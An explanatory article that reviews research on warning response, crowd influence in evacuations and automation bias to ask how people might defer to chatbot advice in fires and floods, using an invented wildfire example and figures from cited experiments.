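# Deference to Chatbots and Automation Complacency in Time-Pressured Emergencies

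## From the first sign of danger to the decision to act

People in danger can ask a chatbot for advice while they also watch the sky, listen for sirens and talk to neighbours. Deference to the chatbot means letting its advice decide what to do when one's own observations or other people's behaviour suggest otherwise. Sociologists have studied public response to disaster warnings for more than half a century, and psychologists have studied reliance on automated aids, such as aircraft monitoring systems, since at least the early 1990s. Chatbots reached the general public only around 2022, so much of the research relevant to their use in emergencies comes from these two older fields, and applying it to someone using a chatbot on a phone takes some care.

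In a hypothetical case, a woman who lives at the edge of a town in dry hill country smells smoke late one afternoon and sees a brown haze over the ridge. Two families across the road are loading their cars. No official alert has reached her, so she asks the AI assistant on her phone whether she should leave. It replies that no evacuation order covers her address and that it is safe to stay. That may be right, but it may also rest on an official web page that nobody has updated for an hour. Two cues favour leaving: the smoke, which disaster researchers call an environmental cue (direct physical evidence of danger or safety), and the neighbours' packing, which they call a social cue.

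### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on studies of floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents to describe how people get from a first sign of danger to a response. The process starts with environmental cues, social cues and warnings, which have no effect unless people receive them, pay attention to them and understand them. The model treats these early steps as largely automatic. What people understand then shapes their beliefs about the threat, what they could do about it, how expert and trustworthy the other parties are, and who is responsible for protecting them. They then work through five questions. The last column of the table adds invented chatbot answers that could settle each question in the wildfire case. That column is an inference, since the model predates chatbots.

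| Stage | Her question | A chatbot answer that could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | The smoke comes from a planned burn |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | The fire is moving away from your street |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | You can drive out or shelter indoors |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | Staying indoors is safer than driving |
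| Implementation | Do I have to do it now? | You have several hours |

If she answers a firm "no" to either of the first two questions, she stays home. If she cannot answer clearly, she looks for information, asking what she needs to know, where she can get it, and whether she needs it now. Whatever she learns, she then goes back to the cues and messages she started from. Lindell and Perry call this loop extremely common in sudden disasters, when people typically check a warning by trying a different source through a different channel.

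People would most naturally turn to a chatbot during this search for information. In many past disasters, callers could not get a phone line, emergency agencies were too busy to answer, and people relied instead on the mass media and on friends, relatives and neighbours. A chatbot can answer at once, as long as the data network is working. Using a chatbot can also affect whether people notice the danger in the first place, because a person reading a screen has less attention for their surroundings.

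Few people go through every stage in order. Lindell and Perry note that an extremely credible source can obtain immediate compliance without explaining the threat or the alternatives. If the woman considers her assistant that credible, one sentence from it could lead her to skip all five questions. People also routinely try to go on seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not, so "safe to stay" probably meets less resistance than "leave now". However, the model was not built to test chatbot advice and provides no estimate of the difference.

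Lindell and Perry also hold that panic is rare, and that poor responses to disaster come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. On that view, a resident who stays because a chatbot gave her a wrong answer may be reasoning well from bad information. Her decision is harder to explain if she can also see signs of danger outside her window and disregards them.

### Milling

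The term "milling" now refers to the period in which people talk to others and look for confirmation before they act. According to a history of the idea on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, the sociologists Turner and Killian used the word for a loosely organised kind of collective activity, and Dennis Mileti later applied it to the way people seek and share information about a warning.

*Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), the National Academies' review of American research on public warnings, lists milling as one of three things people do between receiving an alert and taking protective action, along with gathering the family and getting ready to go. Milling occurs regardless of the hazard, the technology that carries the warning or who sends it. After the false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018, for example, most of the residents who answered the survey described in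 the University of Georgia's *Don’t panic* looked for more information about the attack instead of going straight to shelter.

If the missile had been real, that delay could have killed people, but looking for confirmation was how people could find out that it wasn't. This search, known as milling, takes time but catches errors, so anything that shortens it saves time but may let more errors through. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) compared mobile-phone warnings of different lengths and found that longer ones left people less inclined to search further. The participants reported only what they intended to do, and the messages were warnings rather than reassurances. Still, a full and fluent chatbot answer might also discourage people from checking, even when checking would have shown that the answer was wrong.

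Lindell and Perry describe how ambiguity can keep people seeking and processing information until it is too late to get away. A hedged chatbot reply, followed by a second question and another hedged reply, would fit that description. The chatbot then does harm even if the woman never accepts its advice, because she keeps typing instead of driving away. Experiments on evacuating crowds could test how much smoke, signs and departing neighbours weaken a message's influence.

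### Automation bias, complacency, trust and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The woman shows it if she reads the assistant's reply and doesn't check the fire service's map. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguished two resulting errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the automated system gave no prompt, as when a family ignores the smell of smoke because their fire-alert app is silent. A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite available information that contradicts it. A hotel guest makes this error by taking the staircase an assistant recommends when smoke is already coming from under the staircase door.

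In Skitka's laboratory study, eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing an event. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet the group with the aid gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 events compared with 84. An aid can therefore improve average performance while introducing errors that people without it rarely make. The students were in no danger, had a joystick task to keep up with, and received short prompts instead of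 conversation, so these figures do not transfer to someone consulting a chatbot in a real emergency.

A night guard is complacent if he stops looking at the camera feeds because the smoke-detection software has been right for months, when the software's error rate and the lives at stake call for more checking. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. They also raise an objection to the third element, which is that if complacency exists only where something has gone wrong, it cannot explain why things go wrong. Comparing the guard's rate of checking with the best rate avoids this circularity, and means he can be complacent even on a night without a fire. But the best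 rate is hard to work out for a cockpit instrument, and harder for a chatbot whose accuracy varies from question to question. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) points to other tasks that compete for attention as a reason checking lapses.

Trust is what a person believes or feels about a source. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) says that trust involves a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance means acting on the advice. A resident trusts an assistant if they feel sure it would know about a nearby fire, and relies on it if they unpack the car because of its answer. A tourist alone in a flooded foreign city may rely on a chatbot's directions without trusting them, because they have no others. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people rely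 on systems to save time or effort, which a questionnaire about trust would miss.

Researchers usually measure over-reliance as following wrong advice. The woman over-relies if she stays because the assistant mistakenly tells her she is safe, and the fire reaches her street. Deference means following advice despite conflicting evidence, and it can turn out well. If the haze comes from a planned burn, she is right to follow the assistant rather than her neighbours. An observer cannot tell from her conduct alone whether her deference is good or bad.

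### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which a participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Someone who accepts six of ten wrong recommendations has an over-reliance rate of 60%.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, points out a problem with that count. Suppose the woman had already decided to stay, then read a wrong all-clear, then stayed. The traditional measure records this as over-reliance. Ten of the 22 studies use a stricter measure, which counts only people who began with the right answer and gave it up. It leaves her out because her first answer already matched the advice. The stricter measure is appealing for emergencies,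 since some people who stay would have stayed in any case. But it may leave out too much, because the all-clear could have made her surer of her first decision, so that she sent the neighbours away when they knocked ten minutes later.

Agreement between final answers and advice is even weaker evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked participants to predict from short profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Final answers matched the advice of a single AI in 86% of cases, but participants whose first answer disagreed with the advice switched only 54% of the time. Both figures would be consistent with about 70 of every 100 first answers already agreeing with the AI and about 16 of the other 30 changing to match it. In a second group, which predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend,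 agreement was only slightly lower, at 80%, but switching was much lower, at 33%, so agreement alone hides most of the difference between the two groups.

The same experiment measured over-reliance strictly, by how often participants kept a correct answer when the AI gave a wrong one. They did so 49% of the time in the task about incomes and 73% of the time in the task about reoffending. The participants had little at stake, and the profiles they judged contained nothing as vivid as smoke.

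Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the woman first guesses that the fire will arrive in 20 minutes, the assistant's estimate is 60 and she settles on 40, the weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. It is undefined if the advice equals her first guess, because the formula then divides by zero. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that people on average gave their own estimates more than half the weight. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

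That is little reassurance, because evacuation is a yes-or-no decision and a partial shift in an estimate can reverse it. If the woman needs 30 minutes to pack and drive out, her first guess of 20 means leaving at once with nothing, while her revised guess of 40 gives her time to pack. Giving the advice half the weight changes her behaviour as much as accepting it fully would.

These measures are hard to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation may contain no single moment of advice, and that a user can accept one part of a reply and reject another. A chatbot might reply that the fire is distant, that conditions could change, and that the woman should keep a bag ready. If she packs a bag and stays, it is unclear whether she has followed the advice. The usual method also requires recording a person's first answer before the advice appears, but someone who reaches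 for the phone at the first smell of smoke may not have formed one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether users verify what they read, such as by opening the sources. In an emergency, the equivalent would be tracking whether she looked outside, rang a neighbour or checked the official map after reading the reply.

### Consulting, believing and acting

Discussions of chatbots in emergencies often conflate whether people consult the chatbot, whether they believe it, and whether they follow its advice when other cues contradict it. A survey of how many residents would ask a chatbot during a flood helps answer the first question, and ratings of how convincing a reply seems help answer the second. Answering the third requires a record of what people did when they also had evidence against the advice.

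Whether someone consults an assistant, believes its reply and acts on it are separate questions, and the answer to one is a poor guide to the others. The woman may ask the assistant only to compare its reply with the official map. If it tells her to leave, she may believe it but stay because her husband has the car. Lindell and Perry list the lack of a vehicle, of a safe route and of contact with family members among the things that stop people from carrying out a decision. She may also act on advice she only half believes, as the tourist in the flooded city did.

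The distinction also affects how large the problem looks. In an invented example, 1,000 residents face the fire and 200 of them ask a chatbot. Twenty receive a wrong all-clear, and five of those stay despite the smoke when they would otherwise have left. Those five are a quarter of the residents who received the wrong answer, but only one in 200 of all residents. An experiment that gives every participant wrong advice can estimate the first proportion. Estimating the second also requires knowing how many people ask a chatbot and how often the answer they receive is wrong.

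## Which signs and which people evacuees follow

A chatbot's effect on what people do in an emergency depends on what they would have done without it. The woman in the wildfire case can smell smoke and see her neighbours packing, so her two cues agree. Psychologists and fire engineers have learned most from people whose cues conflict, for example when smoke seeps into a room and nobody else gets up, or when the crowd turns right while a firefighter points left.

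### Staying because others stay

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which a waiting room gradually filled with smoke. Participants waited alone, with two other unsuspecting participants, or with two confederates of the experimenters, who ignored the smoke and stayed where they were. Of the people who waited alone, 75% reported the smoke. Someone reported it in 38% of the rooms with three unsuspecting participants, and 10% of the participants sitting with confederates reported it. If three people each independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would report it more than 98% of the time.

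Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, measured whether people left during a fire alarm, rather than whether they reported smoke. They told 150 participants that the study was about visual attention, and set off the alarm ten minutes into a picture-matching task. A third of the participants were alone. Another third were with a confederate who looked at the alarm and left. The rest were with a confederate who glanced at the alarm and kept working, shrugging if the participant asked what to do. Half of each group were in a real laboratory, and the other half wore a headset that showed a copy of the room, with a virtual bystander in place of the confederate.

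The totals and odds ratios that Kinateder and Warren give imply the following numbers of people walking to the exit.

| Setting | Bystander left | No bystander | Bystander stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real room | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Virtual room | 15 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

In the real room, the presence of one bystander who kept working cut the number of participants who left from 17 to 3. Poor hearing or confusion cannot explain much of this drop, because 91% of the participants there recognised the sound as a fire alarm. In the same experiment, nearly everyone followed when a bystander left.

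### Information and norms

Evacuees may copy other people for two reasons. They may treat what others do as information, since a companion who ignores the alarm may know that it is only a test. They may also want to fit in, and so feel foolish walking out alone whatever they believe about the fire. People who copy others for information should do so less as the direct evidence gets clearer, while for those who copy to fit in, it should matter who the others are and whether they are watching.

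Each explanation has some support. *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment* (Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) cites cinema evacuations in which other people had more influence when the alarm was a bell than when it was a recorded message. A bell is more ambiguous, so this fits the first explanation. The questionnaire results in Kinateder and Warren's fire-alarm study fit it less well. Participants' risk ratings did not differ reliably with what the bystander did, and did not help predict who left. If the passive bystander had kept people in the room by persuading them that there was no fire, those people should have rated the risk lower. However, participants gave their ratings afterwards and may have misremembered how much danger they felt.

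*Self-categorization as a basis of behavioural mimicry* found that people copied members of their own group more than outsiders. They may have wanted to keep the group together or assumed that fellow members knew better, but the study could not determine which. None of the experiments put participants in danger.

A chatbot on someone's phone can give them a reason to think that an alarm is real, but it probably does little to make standing up first less awkward. A reply that the alarm is a test could do more damage, because it would give them a reason to stay seated, which the people around them are already encouraging them to do.

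### Which way to go

People who have decided to leave also watch each other when choosing a route. Lin, Zhu and Li (2020), in *Do people follow the crowd in building emergency evacuation?*, sent participants in Beijing, Los Angeles and London through a virtual metro station during a fire. Computer-controlled figures split up at each junction, and when the split was uneven, participants tended to follow the majority. They did so throughout the evacuation, and more consistently when the majority was larger or an earlier choice had turned out well. Their responses did not differ significantly by culture.

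Even one other person can influence which exit evacuees choose. In the metro station built by Lu and colleagues, participants chose between two equally good exits. When alone, 51% went right. The share was 65% when one virtual evacuee went right, 64% when ten did, and 72% when twenty did. *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation* describes a simulated library fire in which all 100 virtual evacuees took the same route. Participants followed them in 69% of cases when they went left and 73% when they went right. The buildings and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the first person to choose an exit seems to matter far more than the hundredth. Two families loading their cars may therefore influence the woman in the wildfire case almost as much as a whole street would.

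Participants in those experiments saw no evidence that the crowd was wrong, but participants in *Human Decision-Making in Crowds in a Virtual Flood Scenario*, by Arshaghi, Lawson and colleagues, did. The 84 participants stood beside a flooded road and had to reach a rescue team on the other side, either by wading straight across or by taking a longer, dry route over a bridge. In four experiments, the first with 12 people and the others with 24 each, the virtual crowd sometimes took the bridge and sometimes waded. The table shows how many participants entered the water.

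| What the experiment varied | Crowd took the bridge | Crowd waded |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd behaviour only | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Crowd of 5 | 1 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Crowd of 20 | 1 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Rescue team in view | 0 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Rescue team out of view | 0 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Water at chest to shoulder height | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Water at ankle height | 4 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

In every row of the table, more participants entered the water when a crowd was wading. Most still stayed out unless the water was ankle-deep or they could not see where they were going. Water depth made a statistically significant difference, but the size of the crowd and the visibility of the rescue team did not. When the crowd was wading, two-thirds of participants entered ankle-deep water and about a fifth entered chest-deep water, so a strong enough environmental cue can outweigh a social one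 for most people.

The crowd also changed how people saw the hazard. In the second experiment, 46% of participants thought the depth or force of the water had changed between trials, although it had not. In the third, several said the water looked less threatening once others were crossing. A resident who tells a chatbot "The water is shallow, people are walking through it" may likewise be judging the water partly by the people crossing it.

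Participants also took longer to start moving when they saw others take the risk. In the first experiment they averaged 13.8 seconds when the crowd waded, compared with 7.5 seconds when it took the bridge and 7.1 when there was no crowd. The conflicting cues evidently made them stop and think, which resembles, on a small scale, the milling that follows public warnings. However, the virtual water did not push or slow anyone, so participants who entered it felt no force that could have warned them further.

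### A warden against the crowd

Of these experiments, the one by Lu and colleagues comes closest to a conflict between advice and social cues, because it set the crowd against a person in authority rather than the hazard, as in the flood experiments. The 131 participants, mostly staff and students of a New Zealand university, wore headsets that placed them on a virtual train at a metro station. A public address message told them to evacuate. They watched any other passengers get off and head for the right-hand exit. In some trials, a fire warden stood on the platform, blowing a whistle and pointing to the left. Participants then clicked a button to choose an exit.

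Each person made eight choices, four without a warden and four with one. For 66 participants the warden was a metro employee in a high-visibility vest and hard hat, and for the other 65 it was a firefighter in full kit. The table shows the share who went left, the direction in which the warden pointed.

| Evacuees going right | No warden | Metro employee | Firefighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 94% | 94% |
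| 1 | 35% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 | 36% | 86% | 91% |
| 20 | 28% | 85% | 92% |

When twenty people went the other way, the share of participants who followed the metro employee acting as warden fell by about nine percentage points. Most participants had followed the same twenty people when there was no warden.

Lu and colleagues fitted a model in which each exit has a score, and the exit with the higher score is more likely to attract the participant. With N evacuees going right, the scores are

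right = 0.263 + 0.035 × N

left = 2.739 with a metro employee, or 2.739 + 0.559 with a firefighter.

The probability of going left is e^left / (e^left + e^right), where left and right are the scores for the two directions and e is about 2.718. For a metro employee opposed by 20 evacuees, the right-hand score is 0.963 and the probability of going left is about 86%, close to the 85% observed. By the study's estimates, it would take about 78 evacuees to offset one metro employee (2.739 / 0.035) and 94 to offset one firefighter.

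Those two numbers are weakly supported, because nobody in the experiment saw more than 20 evacuees and the model assumes that each additional person adds the same amount of influence. When there was no warden, one evacuee had as much effect as ten, which suggests that this assumption is wrong. If each additional person adds less influence than the last, a crowd of 78 might make hardly any difference. The firefighter's advantage over the employee is also uncertain (p = 0.09), although it has some support from a real disaster. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of the fire at King's Cross underground station in London, where passengers responded more readily to police officers than to station staff.

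People's responses to the crowd varied much more than their responses to the warden. A second version of the model lets the strength of each influence vary from person to person. Its estimates imply that nearly a quarter of participants were less likely to choose an exit the more people used it, while almost everyone was more likely to choose the exit the warden indicated.

Obeying the warden was sensible, because the two exits looked alike, participants saw neither smoke nor flames, and a warden might well know something the passengers did not. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit instruction from someone in uniform outweighs the example of a crowd, but it does not show what people would do if the warden pointed towards smoke. A chatbot's instruction can be just as explicit, but the chatbot wears no uniform and cannot see the platform. Other researchers have used robots in the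 warden's role, which tests more directly whether people grant a machine that kind of authority.

### Why some people avoid the crowd

In several studies, people did not tend to follow the majority, or tended to avoid it. *Exit choice during evacuation* (Kinateder and Warren, 2021) reviews physical experiments by Haghani and Sarvi in which 117 people left rooms and corridors together. The participants did not tend to follow the majority, and simulations suggested that doing so would have slowed the evacuation. In another experiment in the review, people leaving a classroom chose routes that others were not using, even when those routes were longer. When the same people were blindfolded, they held on to each other and moved together.

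Kinateder and Warren suspected that people follow a crowd until it threatens to block the way. They tested this in three virtual-reality experiments with 15 students each. In each participant's 66 trials, an alarm sounded, a crowd of 10 or 20 virtual people walked to two exits in varying proportions, and the participant walked to one of the exits. The first experiment marked the exits with lights, the second used doors one metre wide, and the third used wider doors (the paper gives their width as both two and three metres).

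In the small crowd, participants were more likely to follow the majority as it grew. In the fitted model, the chance of joining it was 49% when six of the ten went one way, 67% when nine did and 76% when all ten did. In the large crowd, the chance was still 48% when 18 of the 20 went one way, but it rose to 70% when all of them did. Twenty people heading for one door could mean a queue, which would explain why participants were less willing to follow. When nobody used the other exit, going there alone seems to have worried them more than queuing.

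The evidence on door width is weaker. If people avoid crowds because of congestion, a large crowd should deter them less at a wide door. Separate tests gave moderate evidence that participants avoided the majority when the doors were narrow and 16 of the 20 went the same way, and found no preference when the doors were wide. But the main analysis found no significant difference between the three experiments, and the 15 participants in each may have been too few to detect one.

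Familiarity can outweigh these influences. People tend to leave a building the way they came in, even when another exit is closer. A crowd may therefore head for the main entrance because each person prefers the door they know, and an observer could mistake this for imitation.

People also look to others more when they can't tell where to go. In *Herd behavior influence on decision-making during evacuation process*, Ni, Xia and colleagues ran drills in a real building and found that herding was most evident at exits and intersections. The eye-tracking thesis *Individual behaviour in emergency evacuations of campus buildings* found that people at intersections looked first at the walls, then at others in view and then at the ground. They paid more attention to the people around them when visibility was low. In the virtual fires reviewed by Lu and colleagues, participants tended to avoid smoky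 exits unless they saw someone else get through.

These conditions explain much of the disagreement about herding. When people can see the exits and a queue is forming, they have good reason not to follow others. In smoke or an unfamiliar building, the people ahead may be their best guide. People in that second situation are also the most likely to consult a chatbot, and they have the least evidence of their own to check its answer against.

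### Do crowds panic?

People can follow a crowd along a bad route without losing their reason or fighting their way out, but writers often treat following a crowd as a mild form of panic. The New Republic's *What 'Mob Mentality' Can Teach Us About Black Friday* brought up frenzied, violent shoppers and then cited a computer-game experiment in which players had only chosen a bad route, by following others away from the exit signs.

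The more common failure in these experiments is doing too little. Participants sat in a room filling with smoke, and 77 of the 150 people who heard Kinateder and Warren's alarm kept matching pictures or at least did not walk to the door. These experiments don't refute the belief that people panic, because it would be unethical to frighten participants enough to test it. Lindell and Perry call panic rare based on stronger evidence from actual disasters.

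Deadly crushes can happen without panic. On 20 February 2003 a fire broke out at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, and a cameraman filmed the evacuation. *Efficient Egress of Escaping Ants Stressed with Temperature*, a study of ants that also reviews evidence on human crowds, describes the footage. At first only some people realised they were in danger, and they began to walk straight towards the exit. Those who left in the first 30 seconds avoided the worst of the crush. Getting out became difficult between 30 seconds and a minute after the fire started. At 1 minute 35 seconds the exit was completely blocked, because everyone had by then understood the danger and headed for the main entrance at once. Each person's choice was reasonable, but the doorway was too narrow for all of them.

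Reassurance is therefore a questionable default for an emergency assistant. It helps prevent panic, which is rare, but may prolong the more common reaction of waiting to see what happens.

### What a headset leaves out

Most of the evidence on exit choice comes from virtual reality, where participants knew they were safe. Kinateder and Warren's fire-alarm study ran the same scene in virtual reality and in a real room. About nine in ten participants in each setting called the alarm realistic, but 68% of those in headsets thought it was part of the experiment, compared with 20% in the real room. None of the participants in headsets took them off and left the building, as someone who believed in the fire would have done. High realism ratings, which many such studies offer as reassurance, are evidently a poor measure of whether participants feel in danger. The metro passengers likewise reported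 little fear or anxiety, though they felt some urgency.

In both the physical and the virtual room, a bystander who left still encouraged others to leave, and one who stayed discouraged them. The discouraging effect was much weaker in virtual reality, perhaps because it is easier to ignore a figure that cannot think badly of you. If so, virtual experiments underestimate how strongly a room full of seated people keeps others in their seats.

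Some researchers have replaced the programmed figures with real people. In *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues (2016) let participants move through a shared virtual space and found that they reproduced typical patterns of real crowds. This solves the problem of artificial companions, but the danger is still simulated.

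Smoke and signs may also affect people differently in a simulation than in a real building. Kinateder and Warren describe a comparison of tests in a real hotel, some of which woke sleeping guests at night without notice, with tests in a model of the same hotel on a computer screen. Most people headed for the nearest emergency exit in both, but exit signs had more effect in the real building and smoke had more effect on the screen. The tests differed in other ways, including the time of day and what participants knew beforehand. Still, visible smoke may not protect people from bad advice as well in a real fire as it does in a simulated one.

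## How people stop checking an automated aid

The participants in the metro-station experiment could not check the fire warden's advice, but pilots and control-room operators can usually check their automated aids against the underlying readings on the gauges in front of them. Psychologists have measured how often operators look at those gauges, what makes them stop, and what they do when the aid is wrong.

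### From a reliable aid to a missed failure

Operators tend to stop checking an automated aid gradually. At first, they compare its output with the raw readings. The readings keep confirming the output, so each comparison takes time and changes nothing. Operators then spend that time on other work that needs their attention. This leaves them prone to omission errors, where they miss a fault that the aid doesn't flag, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation.

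*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two feedback loops that affect how much people check an automated aid. When the aid's advice is correct, people trust it more and check it less, which does no harm as long as the aid works. A failure lowers trust and makes people check more, but a reliable aid seldom fails, so this second loop seldom starts.

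Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this kind of complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were catching about a third of the routine's failures, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose routine varied in reliability.

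When participants only had to monitor the automated routine, they detected its failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was. A reliable aid therefore made people careless only when they also had other tasks to do.

Unreliability in an aid reduces complacency but does not eliminate it. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. They also review eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the screen. Two research teams moved that part to the centre of the screen, but complacency persisted. Having the evidence in view was evidently not enough, so seeing smoke through a window may not lead a person to question what they read on a phone.

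### The false engine fire

In a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, nearly a quarter of the students who had the automated aid followed all six of its wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave a similar test to airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the alerting system's message. During the flight the system gave a false fire warning, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs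 it would be safer to leave the engine running.

They had been trained in the right rule and could state it, but they did not apply it. Residents' answers about whether they would trust a chatbot over the smoke outside may not predict what they would do either.

When the pilots described their decisions, they also tended to remember cues that they would have expected in a real fire but that had not been there. They may have misread the displays at the time or misremembered them later. In either case, interviews with survivors of a real disaster have the same weakness, because someone who followed a chatbot's advice may sincerely report seeing supporting signs that were not there.

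Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

### Second opinions and reminders to check

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed, using 144 students who flew the simulation either alone or in pairs. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation. In training, crews were told either that they could check the aid, that they must check it, or that people tend to make omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

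Neither having a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" made a significant difference to either kind of error. On average, crews followed 3.25 of six wrong recommendations. Crews taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59, while those told only that they could check the aid followed 3.84. The training did not reduce the number of events that crews missed when the aid did not flag them.

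*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with that, but also suggests that the right training can cut commission errors by about a third, at least for the length of an experiment. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is more like the word "Verify" than like that training. A passenger who is calming a child while the driver reads out an assistant's directions may be no more useful as a second checker than the co-pilots were.

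### Not looking, not taking in, and discounting

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after an automated message may not have looked at the other indicators, may have looked without taking them in, or may have read them correctly and believed the message anyway. Manzey and colleagues found a way to distinguish these cases. Their participants, all engineering students, supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Most readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them. Each click revealed a reading for ten seconds, and the computer logged it.

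The aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. They also had other jobs, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. In the first experiment, 18 participants followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven had not finished checking it, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed. Participants who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who opened such readings but missed the error did not.

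In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the readings had been. Eleven of the 88 participants had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low. The aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow, so, like the airline pilots, they remembered evidence that fitted the advice. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

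Eleven people are too few to give firm proportions, but Skitka found further evidence that discounting is uncommon. She gave 200 students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about a plane, a car or a nuclear reactor. Each scenario stated how reliable the two sources were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the averages for the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Students generally chose the source with the better record. If they gave computers extra weight merely for being computers, these averages should have shown it. Skitka concluded that commission errors arise mainly because people fail to check. However, her scenarios told students about the conflict and the reliability of each source, which real emergencies do not.

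In the car and reactor scenarios, the students also tended to side with whichever source recommended acting, such as stopping the car or shutting down the reactor. They did so most when acting was safe or when doing nothing might be disastrous. On that evidence, a woman weighing smoke against a message that it is safe to stay should lean towards leaving. Yet people in the smoke-filled room and the fire-alarm experiment often stayed where they were. The difference may be that the students answered on paper and did not have to stand up in front of anyone.

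Parasuraman and Manzey's review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. When manual and automated tasks compete for attention, operators favour the manual ones. Merritt and colleagues note that this can be rational if the aid is very reliable. The attention explanation fits people who don't look and people who look without taking in what they see. It is a weaker fit for people who take in the information but discount it, though only one of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had done so. According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

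### Is complacency an explanation?

Several researchers have objected to the word "complacency" because it suggests smugness or laziness in people who may have been doing their best. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued that even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. Suppose that a gauge goes into the red for ten seconds at an unpredictable moment, and that a pilot's other duties let her glance at it only every 25 seconds. She will catch 10 in 25 such events, or 40%, and miss the rest even though she is doing the job as well as anyone could.

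In a 2004 paper, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study accidents and human error, called complacency a folk model. They argued that it replaces one label with another without identifying a mechanism, and that no evidence could refute it. Alberdi (2009) makes a related criticism of the term "over-reliance" in research on computer support for health care decisions. The term can misstate the causes of an error and lead organisations to choose training or new procedures when the cause lies elsewhere.

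Researchers can avoid the circularity that Merritt and colleagues warn of by measuring checking before anything goes wrong. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues counted the readings that participants opened while the aid was still right. As the theory predicts, participants who had never seen the aid fail checked less. They opened 92.0% of the readings they needed, compared with 97.4% for those who had seen it fail once.

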